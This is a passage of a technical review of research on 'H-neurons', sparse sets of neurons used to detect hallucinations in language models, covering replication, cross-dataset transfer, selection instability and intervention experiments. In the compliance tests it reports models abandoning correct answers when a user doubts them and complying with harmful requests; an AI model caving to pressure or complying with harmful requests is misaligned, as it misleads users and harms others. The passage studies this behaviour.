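If random neurons carry no information about hallucination, they should score 50% on a balanced test. In the original study they scored about 60% on TriviaQA, so even a tiny random sample of the network contains part of the signal, and a larger sample might contain most of it. Gao and colleagues compared the H-neurons with random sets of the same size. This shows that selection helps when the set is very small, but not how many random neurons would do as well.

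Vankadaru and colleagues varied the number of neurons used for detection. In each model, they took the layer that gave the best detection, ranked its neurons by how well each one separated right from wrong answers, and compared the top neurons with random ones from the same layer. Choosing the top neurons helped mainly when they used fewer than about 50, and the advantage had almost disappeared by about 300. The table shows AUROC for the best selected set, for 500 random neurons and for the whole layer.

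| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Question source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows a problem with the results for three of these models. Vankadaru and colleagues combined four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron, for instance, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one set and 5% in another. A detector that used only which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, and the neurons score barely higher. Random neurons may do well on these models simply because the sets differ in format, which almost any part of the network could register.

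The result for Llama-3.1-8B is much stronger, because predicting from the question's source alone would give only 0.67. Here 500 random neurons, about 3.5% of the layer, did almost as well as the selected ones, and both did better than the whole layer. A classifier that uses all 14,336 neurons can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training data, which may be why adding neurons eventually made detection worse.

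The comparison differs from the original in ways that could favour random neurons. The random neurons came from a layer already chosen for good detection, and neurons drawn from the whole network might carry less information. Ranking neurons one at a time can also select near-duplicates, which an L1 penalty would avoid. A few dozen neurons chosen by the penalty might therefore keep their advantage over random neurons as the number of neurons grows.

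*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) avoided the problem of mixed question sets by ranking neurons from all layers on one collection of factual statements, then training and testing detectors separately on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Large random sets of neurons were again competitive, and selection was useful mainly for very small sets. Both studies support the same reading of the original result, that a detector can work with very few well-chosen neurons even though the information is spread over many more.

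Both studies measured neuron activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. That activity can't reflect the specific wrong answer the model goes on to give, though it may reflect how familiar the subject is. Gao and colleagues focused on answer tokens, which could carry additional information, and Orgad and colleagues found that they do. On TriviaQA, their detector for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer.

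### Detectors that use the whole hidden state

Orgad and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden state, the full vector of numbers at one layer, instead of selecting neurons. They used the layer that worked best. At the answer tokens on TriviaQA, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues reported accuracy instead, and for other models, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

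In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector more directly by giving both the same number of inputs. Detectors using selected neurons performed about as well as those using the hidden state. According to the instructions for Gao and colleagues' code, replacing the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which lets the classifier use all the neurons, typically raises accuracy by only 1% to 3%. A small set of neurons therefore captures most of what a linear classifier can find, but anyone who only wants to detect hallucinations has little reason to restrict the classifier to H-neurons.

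Orgad and colleagues also tested a simpler method that needs no trained classifier. They measured the model's confidence by the lowest score it gave to any token in its answer. On TriviaQA, this method reached 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A classifier trained on the hidden state did 10 points better for Mistral but only 4 points better for Llama, so in some models the output probabilities already contain much of the information that helps detect errors.

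## Whether the same neurons turn up in other datasets and subjects

If hallucination is localised in a handful of neurons, and not merely detectable from them, a search using new questions should find the same neurons. Gao and colleagues selected neurons using only TriviaQA, so their results don't show whether other questions would have led to the same selection. Two follow-up studies from 2026 trained classifiers on several datasets, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, every classifier worked to some extent on the datasets it wasn't trained on, while in the second, most classifiers failed on them.

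### Repeating the search on two Gemma models

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues ran the search separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma trained further on medical data. The table shows how many neurons each search selected and how well those neurons detected errors on the same kind of question.

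| Questions | Gemma neurons | Gemma AUROC | MedGemma neurons | MedGemma AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection replicated with very few neurons, though only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that their gains over a baseline exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they measure their own gains as AUROC above 0.5 and the original gains as accuracy above that of random neurons. A fairer comparison uses the accuracy of classifiers trained on TriviaQA, with equal weight given to true and false answers. For Gemma 3 4B, this accuracy averages about 73% over the three datasets in the original study and 72% in the new one.

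The two studies also label answers differently. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as a wrong answer and label a question as hallucinated if none of ten answers is right. A model that said "I don't know" ten times would therefore count as hallucinating, whereas the original study excluded such cases. Cavus and colleagues also keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that are more active on correct answers.

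*Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a project page on a separate replication, reports results closer to the original's. Its classifier used 38 neurons, against about 35 in the original, and labelled 76.5% of TriviaQA answers correctly, against 76.9%. The sampling can put the same question in both the training and test sets, but removing the repeated questions in this replication lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

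### Why an L1 penalty picks one neuron over another

Suppose the scores of neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9. In the simplified case used earlier, let the best weight without a penalty be 0.60 for A alone and 0.58 for B alone. An L1 penalty of 0.5 reduces A's weight to 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A then already provides part of the prediction B would provide, so adding B would reduce the error by only 0.58 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.49 per unit of weight. The penalty adds 0.50 per unit, which is more than that reduction, so B gets a weight of zero.

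In another sample of questions, the starting values might be 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B. B would get a weight of 0.10 and A would get a weight of zero. The two classifiers would make nearly the same predictions, although they would share no neurons. An L2 penalty of the same strength would keep both neurons, with weights of about 0.26 and 0.23 in the first sample.

Cavus and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemma 3 4B. Of 22 selected neurons, including ten from a second TriviaQA run, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search had left out. A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half their variation, so these partners are not copies. Without a figure for ordinary neurons, it is unclear whether H-neurons are unusual in having such partners, but either way the list would be hard to call unique.

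Cavus and colleagues repeated the neuron selection on five resampled versions of the training data and measured the overlap between each pair of lists, defined as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of nine that share six neurons have an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar average, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds. Random lists from a network of 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so the selection does pick up something in the model, but it doesn't choose the same set of neurons each time.

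The type of penalty mattered even more. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons for each dataset, one of the ten TriviaQA neurons reappeared, two of the eight for BioASQ, and none of the four for NQ-Open.

Changing only the strength of an L1 penalty can also reorder the neurons. *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to the results ledger, examines the neuron with the largest weight in the 38-neuron classifier. Its weight was 12.2, and the next largest was 7.4. The neuron dropped out when the penalty was about three times as strong, and ranked eleventh when the penalty was a tenth as strong. Its AUROC when used alone was 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the best single neuron. The appendix attributes the large weight to the L1 penalty choosing one neuron from a correlated group. That may be right, but the neuron's strongest correlation was only 0.49,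 so the result is better evidence that the weights are sensitive to the penalty than that the neurons are near-duplicates.

The list also depends on the token position where researchers measure neuron activity. When Vankadaru and colleagues repeated their ranking at different positions, the top-50 lists had fewer than four neurons in common on average in each of their four models.

### Neurons that came up more than once

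In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three lists. Four shared neurons is far more than expected by chance, since random lists of ten and eight neurons would share even one only about once in 4,400 tries.

The strongest candidate for a shared neuron is number 4146 in layer 16. The search selected it in Gemma for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again in MedGemma for BioASQ. The matching position is meaningful because MedGemma was built on Gemma, whereas neuron 4146 in a Llama model would be unrelated. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 was also selected in both models, in Gemma for TriviaQA and NQ-Open and in MedGemma for BioASQ.

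Cavus and colleagues suggest that these neurons may belong to a partly shared mechanism, though they caution that neuron 4146 may only represent a group of similar neurons. The same neurons might also recur because of how the search selects them. Unless researchers first put all scores on a common scale, an L1 penalty favours neurons whose scores vary widely, because a small weight on them has a large effect. Such a neuron might come up even in searches that have nothing to do with truth. Researchers could check this by running the same search for an unrelated label, such as the topic of the question.

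The classifiers transferred better than one would expect from so few shared neurons. The table gives the AUROC in Gemma 3 4B for each combination of training and test questions.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two searches had selected entirely different neurons. This can happen because, as in the example of A and B, a classifier can use either of two correlated neurons. The score for NQ-Open classifiers on NQ-Open questions was 0.702 here and 0.628 in the earlier run, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

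The BioASQ classifier was nearly perfect on BioASQ questions but poor on the other two datasets, which suggests that it relied partly on features peculiar to BioASQ. With its original cut-off for flagging an answer, it did no better than guessing on those two datasets. Even with an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.65, it would therefore be of little use there until someone chose a new cut-off.

### Six subjects and five models

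Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on six subjects, each represented by one dataset, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects were the same and 0.563 when they differed. The table breaks these results down by test subject. The last column is the average for classifiers trained on the other five subjects.

| Test subject | What the model had to do | Same subject | Other subjects |
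|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer quiz questions in its own words | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of financial text | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Make a two-way moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Computer code | Say whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.515 |

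Every model showed a large gap, from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini. The classifiers barely worked on code, even when they were trained on it. Leaving code out raises the two averages to 0.82 and 0.59, so code doesn't account for the gap.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different sets of hallucination neurons. They infer this from the classifiers' scores rather than from a comparison of the neurons selected for each subject. The scores alone can't establish this, since two classifiers could use the same neurons with different weights.

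Several of these tasks also have little to do with hallucination. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's earnings as positive has misjudged its tone without inventing a fact, and most wrong moral judgements don't involve invented facts either. Calling flawed code safe is a false statement about the world, but the model reaches it by analysing code in the prompt and can make the mistake without lacking any fact. Only the quiz questions ask the model to supply a fact in its own words, as the original study did.

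### Transfers worse than chance

In 42 of the 150 transfers between subjects, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.210, for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral judgements in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi take such cases as evidence that neurons which predict errors in one subject predict correct answers in another.

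A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned which answer the model gave. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a model's wrong answers on the code questions are "yes" and 80% of its right answers are "no". A classifier that detects only whether the answer is "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.8. If 30% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones on the moral questions are "yes", the same classifier would score 0.3 there. It would not be detecting whether answers are true on either set. The actual code classifier in the Nemotron case scored only 0.563 on code itself, so it can't have learned much about errors.

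*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a similar reversal with a clearer cause. The researchers trained classifiers on the hidden states of models reading true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers, these classifiers classified almost all such statements correctly and almost all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to surface features of the sentences. In the middle layers, the same kind of classifier worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

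Some of the individual scores are also imprecise because the test sets were small. Llama's moral test had only 26 answers, and a classifier trained on general knowledge scored higher on it (0.876) than one trained on moral judgements (0.805). Small samples can't explain the overall gap, which appears in all five models, but they make the result for any one pair of subjects weak evidence.

### Whether the subject or the task matters

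Vaddi and Vaddi use a different dataset for each subject, so the task and the answer format change along with the subject. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes the same problem in research on reasoning, where a classifier that seems to detect a type of reasoning may only be detecting which benchmark an example came from.

The best transfers between subjects fit this explanation. In Mistral-7B, a classifier trained on law scored 0.873 on science, and one trained on science scored 0.845 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share a kind of structured reasoning. But they are also the only two subjects in which the model chose from several written answers, which could explain the high scores equally well.

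A classifier can fail to transfer even when the subject stays the same. All four datasets used by Vankadaru and colleagues are medical. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers transferred well between two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.821. A classifier trained on PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research findings, scored only 0.555 and 0.543 on the exams. Poulis and colleagues used a narrower subject, the locations of cities. Their classifiers worked well across simple statements but transferred poorly to statements that required counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany.

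By contrast, Gao et al. and Cavus et al. changed the subject from general knowledge to biomedicine but still asked short factual questions, and detection still mostly worked. The two follow-ups are therefore compatible, since classifiers tend to transfer between sets of factual questions and to fail between different kinds of task.

Classifiers do not always transfer between datasets. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained classifiers on hidden states and found that they transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but not to BioASQ or mathematics. They used different models, read the activity at the end of the answer, and had a language model judge whether answers were right. Any of these differences might explain why their classifiers did not transfer to BioASQ.

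The follow-ups also score neurons differently. Vaddi and Vaddi multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its output weights, but don't divide by the length of the layer's total output, as the original CETT formula does. If every neuron in a layer became twice as active, Vaddi and Vaddi's scores would double, while the original CETT scores would stay the same. This could make a classifier sensitive to how active a layer is overall. The scoring difference probably isn't the main cause of the failed transfers, since Vankadaru and colleagues detected errors about equally well with CETT and with raw activations. However, they did not compare the two measures for transfer between datasets.

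Superficial cues can limit transfer even among factual questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on TriviaQA using a method designed to remove such cues. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the classifiers to tell whether the word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style did not indicate whether the word was appropriate.

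In Gemma-2-2B, the new classifier did slightly worse than a conventional one on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.759 against 0.769) but much better on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects (0.653 against 0.541). It also did better in four of the five other transfers that Bhandari and colleagues tested. Part of the improvement may come from the two methods reading the hidden state at different tokens. Still, this is good evidence that some failures to transfer come from the training labels rather than from differences in how the model makes errors.

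### One mechanism or several

A classifier trained on one dataset can fail on another even when the two share a signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B. Those trained on factual and other simple statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single linear classifier trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth signals that apply widely and others that apply only to particular kinds of statement.

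Azizian and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all datasets together worked about as well as adding up classifiers trained on each dataset separately. A joint classifier may therefore combine separate signals from the different datasets. In a harder test, they left one dataset out of training, and their classifiers did substantially worse on it. Vaddi and Vaddi trained on one subject at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether a classifier trained on five subjects would work on the sixth.

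Comparing classifiers' weights is also inconclusive, because classifiers with perpendicular weights can make identical predictions. If neurons A and B were exact copies, a classifier using only A and one using only B would have perpendicular weights but agree on every answer. This limits what can be concluded from *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which reports that the directions separating right from wrong answers on three question sets were close to perpendicular in five models, even though two of the sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Biology, cover science. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary measure of similarity between two classifiers explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a version that accounts for correlations in the data explained 98%.

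Vaddi and Vaddi's results are strong evidence that no set of neurons detects errors in every task, at least in models of this size. They are much weaker evidence about whether invented facts have a common cause, because only one of the six datasets asked for facts in free text. Cavus and colleagues have better evidence on that question. Their classifiers found a signal common to three sets of factual questions. One would expect this if a single mechanism produced the errors, but also if the neurons responded to unfamiliar subjects, whatever the cause of the error.

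### Larger models

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that models with 70 billion parameters or more might develop more universal signals. The follow-ups that selected neurons used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the evidence on larger models comes from the original study. In it, Gao and colleagues tested three larger models, with 24, 27 and 70 billion parameters, again training only on TriviaQA. The table shows their published accuracy figures, averaged separately for the three smaller and the three larger models.

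| Test questions | Three smaller models (4 to 8 billion) | Three larger models (24 to 70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75.1% | 82.4% |
| NQ-Open | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| BioASQ | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Invented things | 68.7% | 93.1% |

The larger models' neurons did better on TriviaQA, but that advantage almost disappeared on NQ-Open and BioASQ. The larger models had a clear lead only on questions about invented things. Those questions may be easier for a detector, because a made-up name is unfamiliar in a way that an obscure real one may not be.

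## What happens when the neurons are suppressed or amplified

To test whether the H-neurons do more than predict errors, Gao and colleagues changed the neurons' activity while the models were running. This changed how likely the models were to go along with a prompt, but later studies that measured factual accuracy mostly found little effect.

### Activation scaling

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of each H-neuron at every token by a factor α between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 silences the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples its activation. The model's weights stay the same.

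A neuron's contribution to its layer then grows almost in proportion to α. If h is the block's normal output and hⱼ is the part that neuron j adds, the changed output is h + (α − 1)hⱼ, and the neuron's CETT score becomes

CETTⱼ(α) = α‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h + (α − 1)hⱼ‖

Suppose a neuron's contribution hⱼ is 1% as long as the layer's output h, so its score is 0.01. Tripling the contribution changes the length of the output by at most 2%, so the new score is between 0.0294 and 0.0306, close to three times the old one. The approximation fails for a neuron with a large score. If the score is 0.5 and the contribution points in the same direction as the rest of the output, tripling it gives a score of 1.5/2 = 0.75 instead of 1.5. Gao and colleagues assume that every neuron's score is tiny. That is reasonable for a typical neuron in a layer of 10,000, though an L1 penalty may favour neurons with unusually large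 scores.

The formula describes only the output of one layer. Later layers process the altered output nonlinearly, so tripling a neuron's contribution may not triple its effect on behaviour.

### Four tests of compliance

The first test, FalseQA, consists of questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers, and GPT-4o judged whether the model corrected the premise. In the second, part of the FaithEval benchmark, the model reads a passage containing invented facts and answers a question about it. In the third, the model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Gao and colleagues counted how often the model then changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The fourth measured how often models complied with harmful requests.

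Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 percentage points per unit of α for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. At those rates, silencing the neurons would lower compliance by two or three points, and tripling their activation would raise it by five or six.

Some models departed from this trend. As α rose, Gemma-3-4B gave in to the doubting user more often at first, then less often. Some models' compliance with false premises and harmful requests dipped at intermediate values of α. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes a model's internal activity outside its usual range.

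The paper compares H-neurons with random neurons for detection but describes no such comparison for scaling, so it is unclear how much scaling any few dozen neurons would change compliance. General damage to a model could raise compliance, since a model that has lost some knowledge is less able to spot a false premise and may be easier to talk out of a right answer. But damage does not easily explain why compliance falls when α is below 1, so the suppression results are better evidence than the amplification results.

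### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues propose that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the answer is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday still gives a date when asked, because the user expects one. If the same neurons drive both guessing and other kinds of compliance, scaling them should affect both, though the four tests mostly concern kinds of compliance other than guessing.

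The misleading-context test is the weakest support for the hypothesis. FaithEval's answer key follows the passage even where the passage is false, and the "compliance rate" is the model's accuracy on the benchmark, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task as set. Anyone using a model to summarise a document would want a high score here. Under the older definition of hallucination from summarisation research, contradicting the passage would be the error.

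A narrower explanation is that the neurons make a model give more weight to the prompt and less to its memory. This would account for the results on false premises, misleading passages and doubting users without any general tendency to please. It would not explain an invented birthday, because the prompt contains no date to adopt. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could suppress the neurons and count how often the model says "I don't know" to an ordinary question it can't answer. For each model, Gao and colleagues had 1,000 quiz questions that it always got wrong, which would suit this test, but they don't report the result.

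The false-premise test comes closest to measuring hallucination, because a model that describes a cat's feathers has stated a falsehood. But GPT-4o judged only whether the model corrected the premise, and most questions about obscure facts have no false premise to correct. Later papers sometimes overstate the finding. For example, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that suppressing the neurons reduces errors on factual questions, but Gao and colleagues don't report that result.

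### Effects on factual accuracy

Vaddi and Vaddi measured error rates directly. They scaled the top H-neurons for each of their six subjects in three models, using 200 new questions per subject. Silencing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019, or about two more wrong answers per thousand, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

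This average could obscure a small effect on invented facts, because only one of the six subjects, the quiz questions, required the model to state facts in its own words. If silencing the neurons changed the error rate on quiz questions by one percentage point and did nothing elsewhere, the average would move by 0.17 points. A large effect on quiz questions would have been visible in the average unless changes in other subjects cancelled it.

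In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus and colleagues tested 500 short factual questions per condition, with five random seeds. The table shows the share of answers that were correct.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-neurons silenced | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

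Silencing the H-neurons made both models slightly less accurate, and so did doubling their activations. If these neurons controlled errors, suppressing and amplifying them should change accuracy in opposite directions.

Cavus and colleagues' significance test compares silencing the H-neurons with leaving the model alone, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. They don't state the scaling factor for the random neurons, but it was probably zero. If so, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-neurons, a difference of about five answers in 500. On BioASQ, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the H-neurons did, and in the other direction. The experiment shows that silencing a few neurons can disturb a model, but gives little reason to think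 H-neurons matter more than others.

Vankadaru and colleagues directly compared the selected neurons with random ones on medical questions, intervening at the layer where detection was strongest. On their measure of how much the models' output changed, the selected neurons scored 0.012 and random ones 0.008. The difference of 0.0042 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have a slight advantage but almost certainly not a large one. Stronger steering did not make answers reliably more or less correct. Two other methods, which shifted the layer's activity along a single direction instead of changing chosen neurons, worked no better.

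None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit from targeted steering. Some of these tests were unlikely to detect one. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on only 89 questions in one dataset, so the fifth of the data held out for testing would contain about 18 hallucinations. The null results are more convincing on the two sets of exam questions, where errors were common.

All three studies could also have missed an increase in abstentions, the effect that the over-compliance hypothesis most clearly predicts. Suppressing a tendency to guess should produce more abstentions, not more correct answers, because the model still lacks the fact. Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Vaddi and Vaddi compared each answer with a key, which "I don't know" would not match. Vankadaru and colleagues used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which leave little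 room to abstain.

Suppose a model gets 496 of 1,000 questions right and 504 wrong, and silencing some neurons turns 24 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones into "I don't know". Accuracy falls to 47.2%, as in the TriviaQA experiment, but false answers fall from 504 to 404. There is no evidence that this happened in Gemma, but the published accuracy doesn't rule it out.

### Later attempts at steering

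Gao and colleagues call simple suppression or amplification "insufficient for effective control" because developers also have to keep the model helpful. Chen and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result so far by choosing neurons more carefully and for a narrower task. They asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and checked each one's title, author list, year, venue (journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier).

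For each of these five fields, they searched for neurons using a mix of L1 and L2 penalties. They repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of these runs, which is more stable than a single L1 search. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million. The table shows each field's accuracy after scaling its own neurons and after silencing random ones.

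| Field | Unchanged | Silenced | Doubled | Quadrupled | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Silencing the neurons improved titles and author lists by more than six points, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. The average gain was about one point. Each condition had only about 100 references, so six points is about six references.

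The comparison with random neurons is more favorable to the method, since targeted silencing did better on four fields and almost equally well on the fifth (p = 0.062). But silencing random neurons lowered the score on titles by 16 points. This is surprising for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million, and very different from the negligible effect that Vaddi and Vaddi found. Reference lists may be unusually sensitive to small disturbances. If so, the six-point gain over the unchanged model could also be accidental.

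Amplification gives more consistent evidence. Accuracy fell in all five fields when Chen and colleagues amplified the neurons twofold, and fell further at fourfold. The p-value of 0.031 they report for fourfold amplification is the lowest their test could give with five fields. However, they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general disruption than a specific increase in false titles.

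The only check on other abilities was whether the output kept the required format, which it did in at least 97% of cases. Chen and colleagues did not test fluency or knowledge outside citations. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, but they name doing so as the most important follow-up, since an intervention might change factual accuracy by making the model worse at everything.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) did test general ability in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Their 50 "H-Nodes" are entries in the hidden state, not feed-forward neurons, but were selected in a similar way, by their weights in a classifier that predicts hallucination. When the classifier estimates the chance of hallucination at above 45%, the method reduces any H-Node whose value is higher than usual for true answers. In LLaMA 3-8B, this raised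 the number of correct answers by four on a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

Yocam and colleagues report exactly zero change in how well the model predicted ordinary text and in its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An exact zero may mean that the method rarely switched on during those tests. That would be useful in practice, but it would not show that the model can perform as well without the activity the method removes.

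### Markers and causes

Vaddi and Vaddi interpret H-neurons as "diagnostic markers" of hallucination that are not enough to control it. If a neuron merely responds to obscure names, for example, silencing it would not supply a birthday that the model lacks.

If such a neuron also helped the model detect gaps in its knowledge, silencing it could even make false answers more common. The compliance results are some evidence against this for the H-neurons as a group, because suppressing them made models more likely to challenge a false premise.

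A neuron can also be a real cause and still show no effect when researchers silence it. Suppose that 100 neurons each add one unit of pressure to answer, and that the model answers instead of abstaining whenever the total exceeds 50. The neurons carry nearly the same information, so an L1 penalty selects only nine. Silencing those nine lowers the total from 100 to 91, and tripling them raises it to 118. The model answers in every case, even though the 100 neurons together cause it to answer.

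Vankadaru et al. and Derogar Odolou et al. both found that large random sets of neurons detected hallucinations about as well as selected ones, which makes such redundancy plausible. But redundancy alone does not show that the H-neurons cause hallucinations, since many neurons could carry the same marker of hallucination without causing it.

Amplification has a different weakness as a test, because tripling a neuron's activity may push it to a level it never reaches in normal use. If compliance then rises, the neuron can influence compliance, but it may not cause the compliance that users ordinarily see.

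A better test for redundancy would be to silence a group of correlated neurons and compare the result with silencing an equally large random group. Cavus and colleagues propose using neurons that correlate with the H-neurons as a comparison group but have not yet done so. Researchers can also choose components by their measured effect on the output instead of their ability to predict errors. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports such an experiment on attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. Removing the heads that had promoted hallucination in earlier tests lowered the hallucination rate in new cases, while removing the same number of random heads left it nearly unchanged.

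## Whether the neurons date from pretraining, and what that says about the cause

Suppressing neurons in a finished assistant can't show when in training they took on their role, so Gao and colleagues compared six instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. They concluded that the H-neurons emerge during pretraining, and they attribute this to the next-token objective. Their tests give good evidence of when the neurons emerge but very little evidence of whether the next-token objective is the cause.

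### Applying the detectors to the base models

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron keeps its position in the network. This let Gao and colleagues take the classifier they had trained on an instruction-tuned model and apply it unchanged to the same neurons in the base model. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers added a line beginning "Answer:" after each question and stopped the output at the end of that line.

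The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six base models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. On TriviaQA it exceeded 0.86 for both Mistral models. The published results for the instruction-tuned versions are accuracy figures, which can be roughly converted to AUROC by assuming that the classifier's scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. The 78.4% accuracy for Mistral-7B then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87, and the 81.0% for Mistral-Small to about 0.89. If that assumption holds, most of the signal in these two models was there before post-training.

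Keeping the classifier unchanged makes this a demanding test. AUROC stays the same if post-training multiplies every neuron's score by the same factor, but it can change if some neurons become stronger relative to others. A classifier retrained on the base model could adapt to such differences and might detect errors better.

Chance, however, is an easy standard to beat. In the instruction-tuned models, classifiers using random neurons labelled about 62% of TriviaQA answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 on the same assumption. Gao and colleagues did not test random neurons in the base models, where they would probably beat chance too. The Mistral results are well above 0.67, but an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.65 in another model would be little reason to think its H-neurons predicted hallucination better than random neurons before post-training.

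### How much post-training changed the neurons

If post-training had built the H-neurons, it should have changed their weights more than those of most other neurons. Gao and colleagues measured the change by its angle. If w is a set of weights in the base model and w′ the same set after instruction tuning, then

drift = 1 − cos(w, w′)

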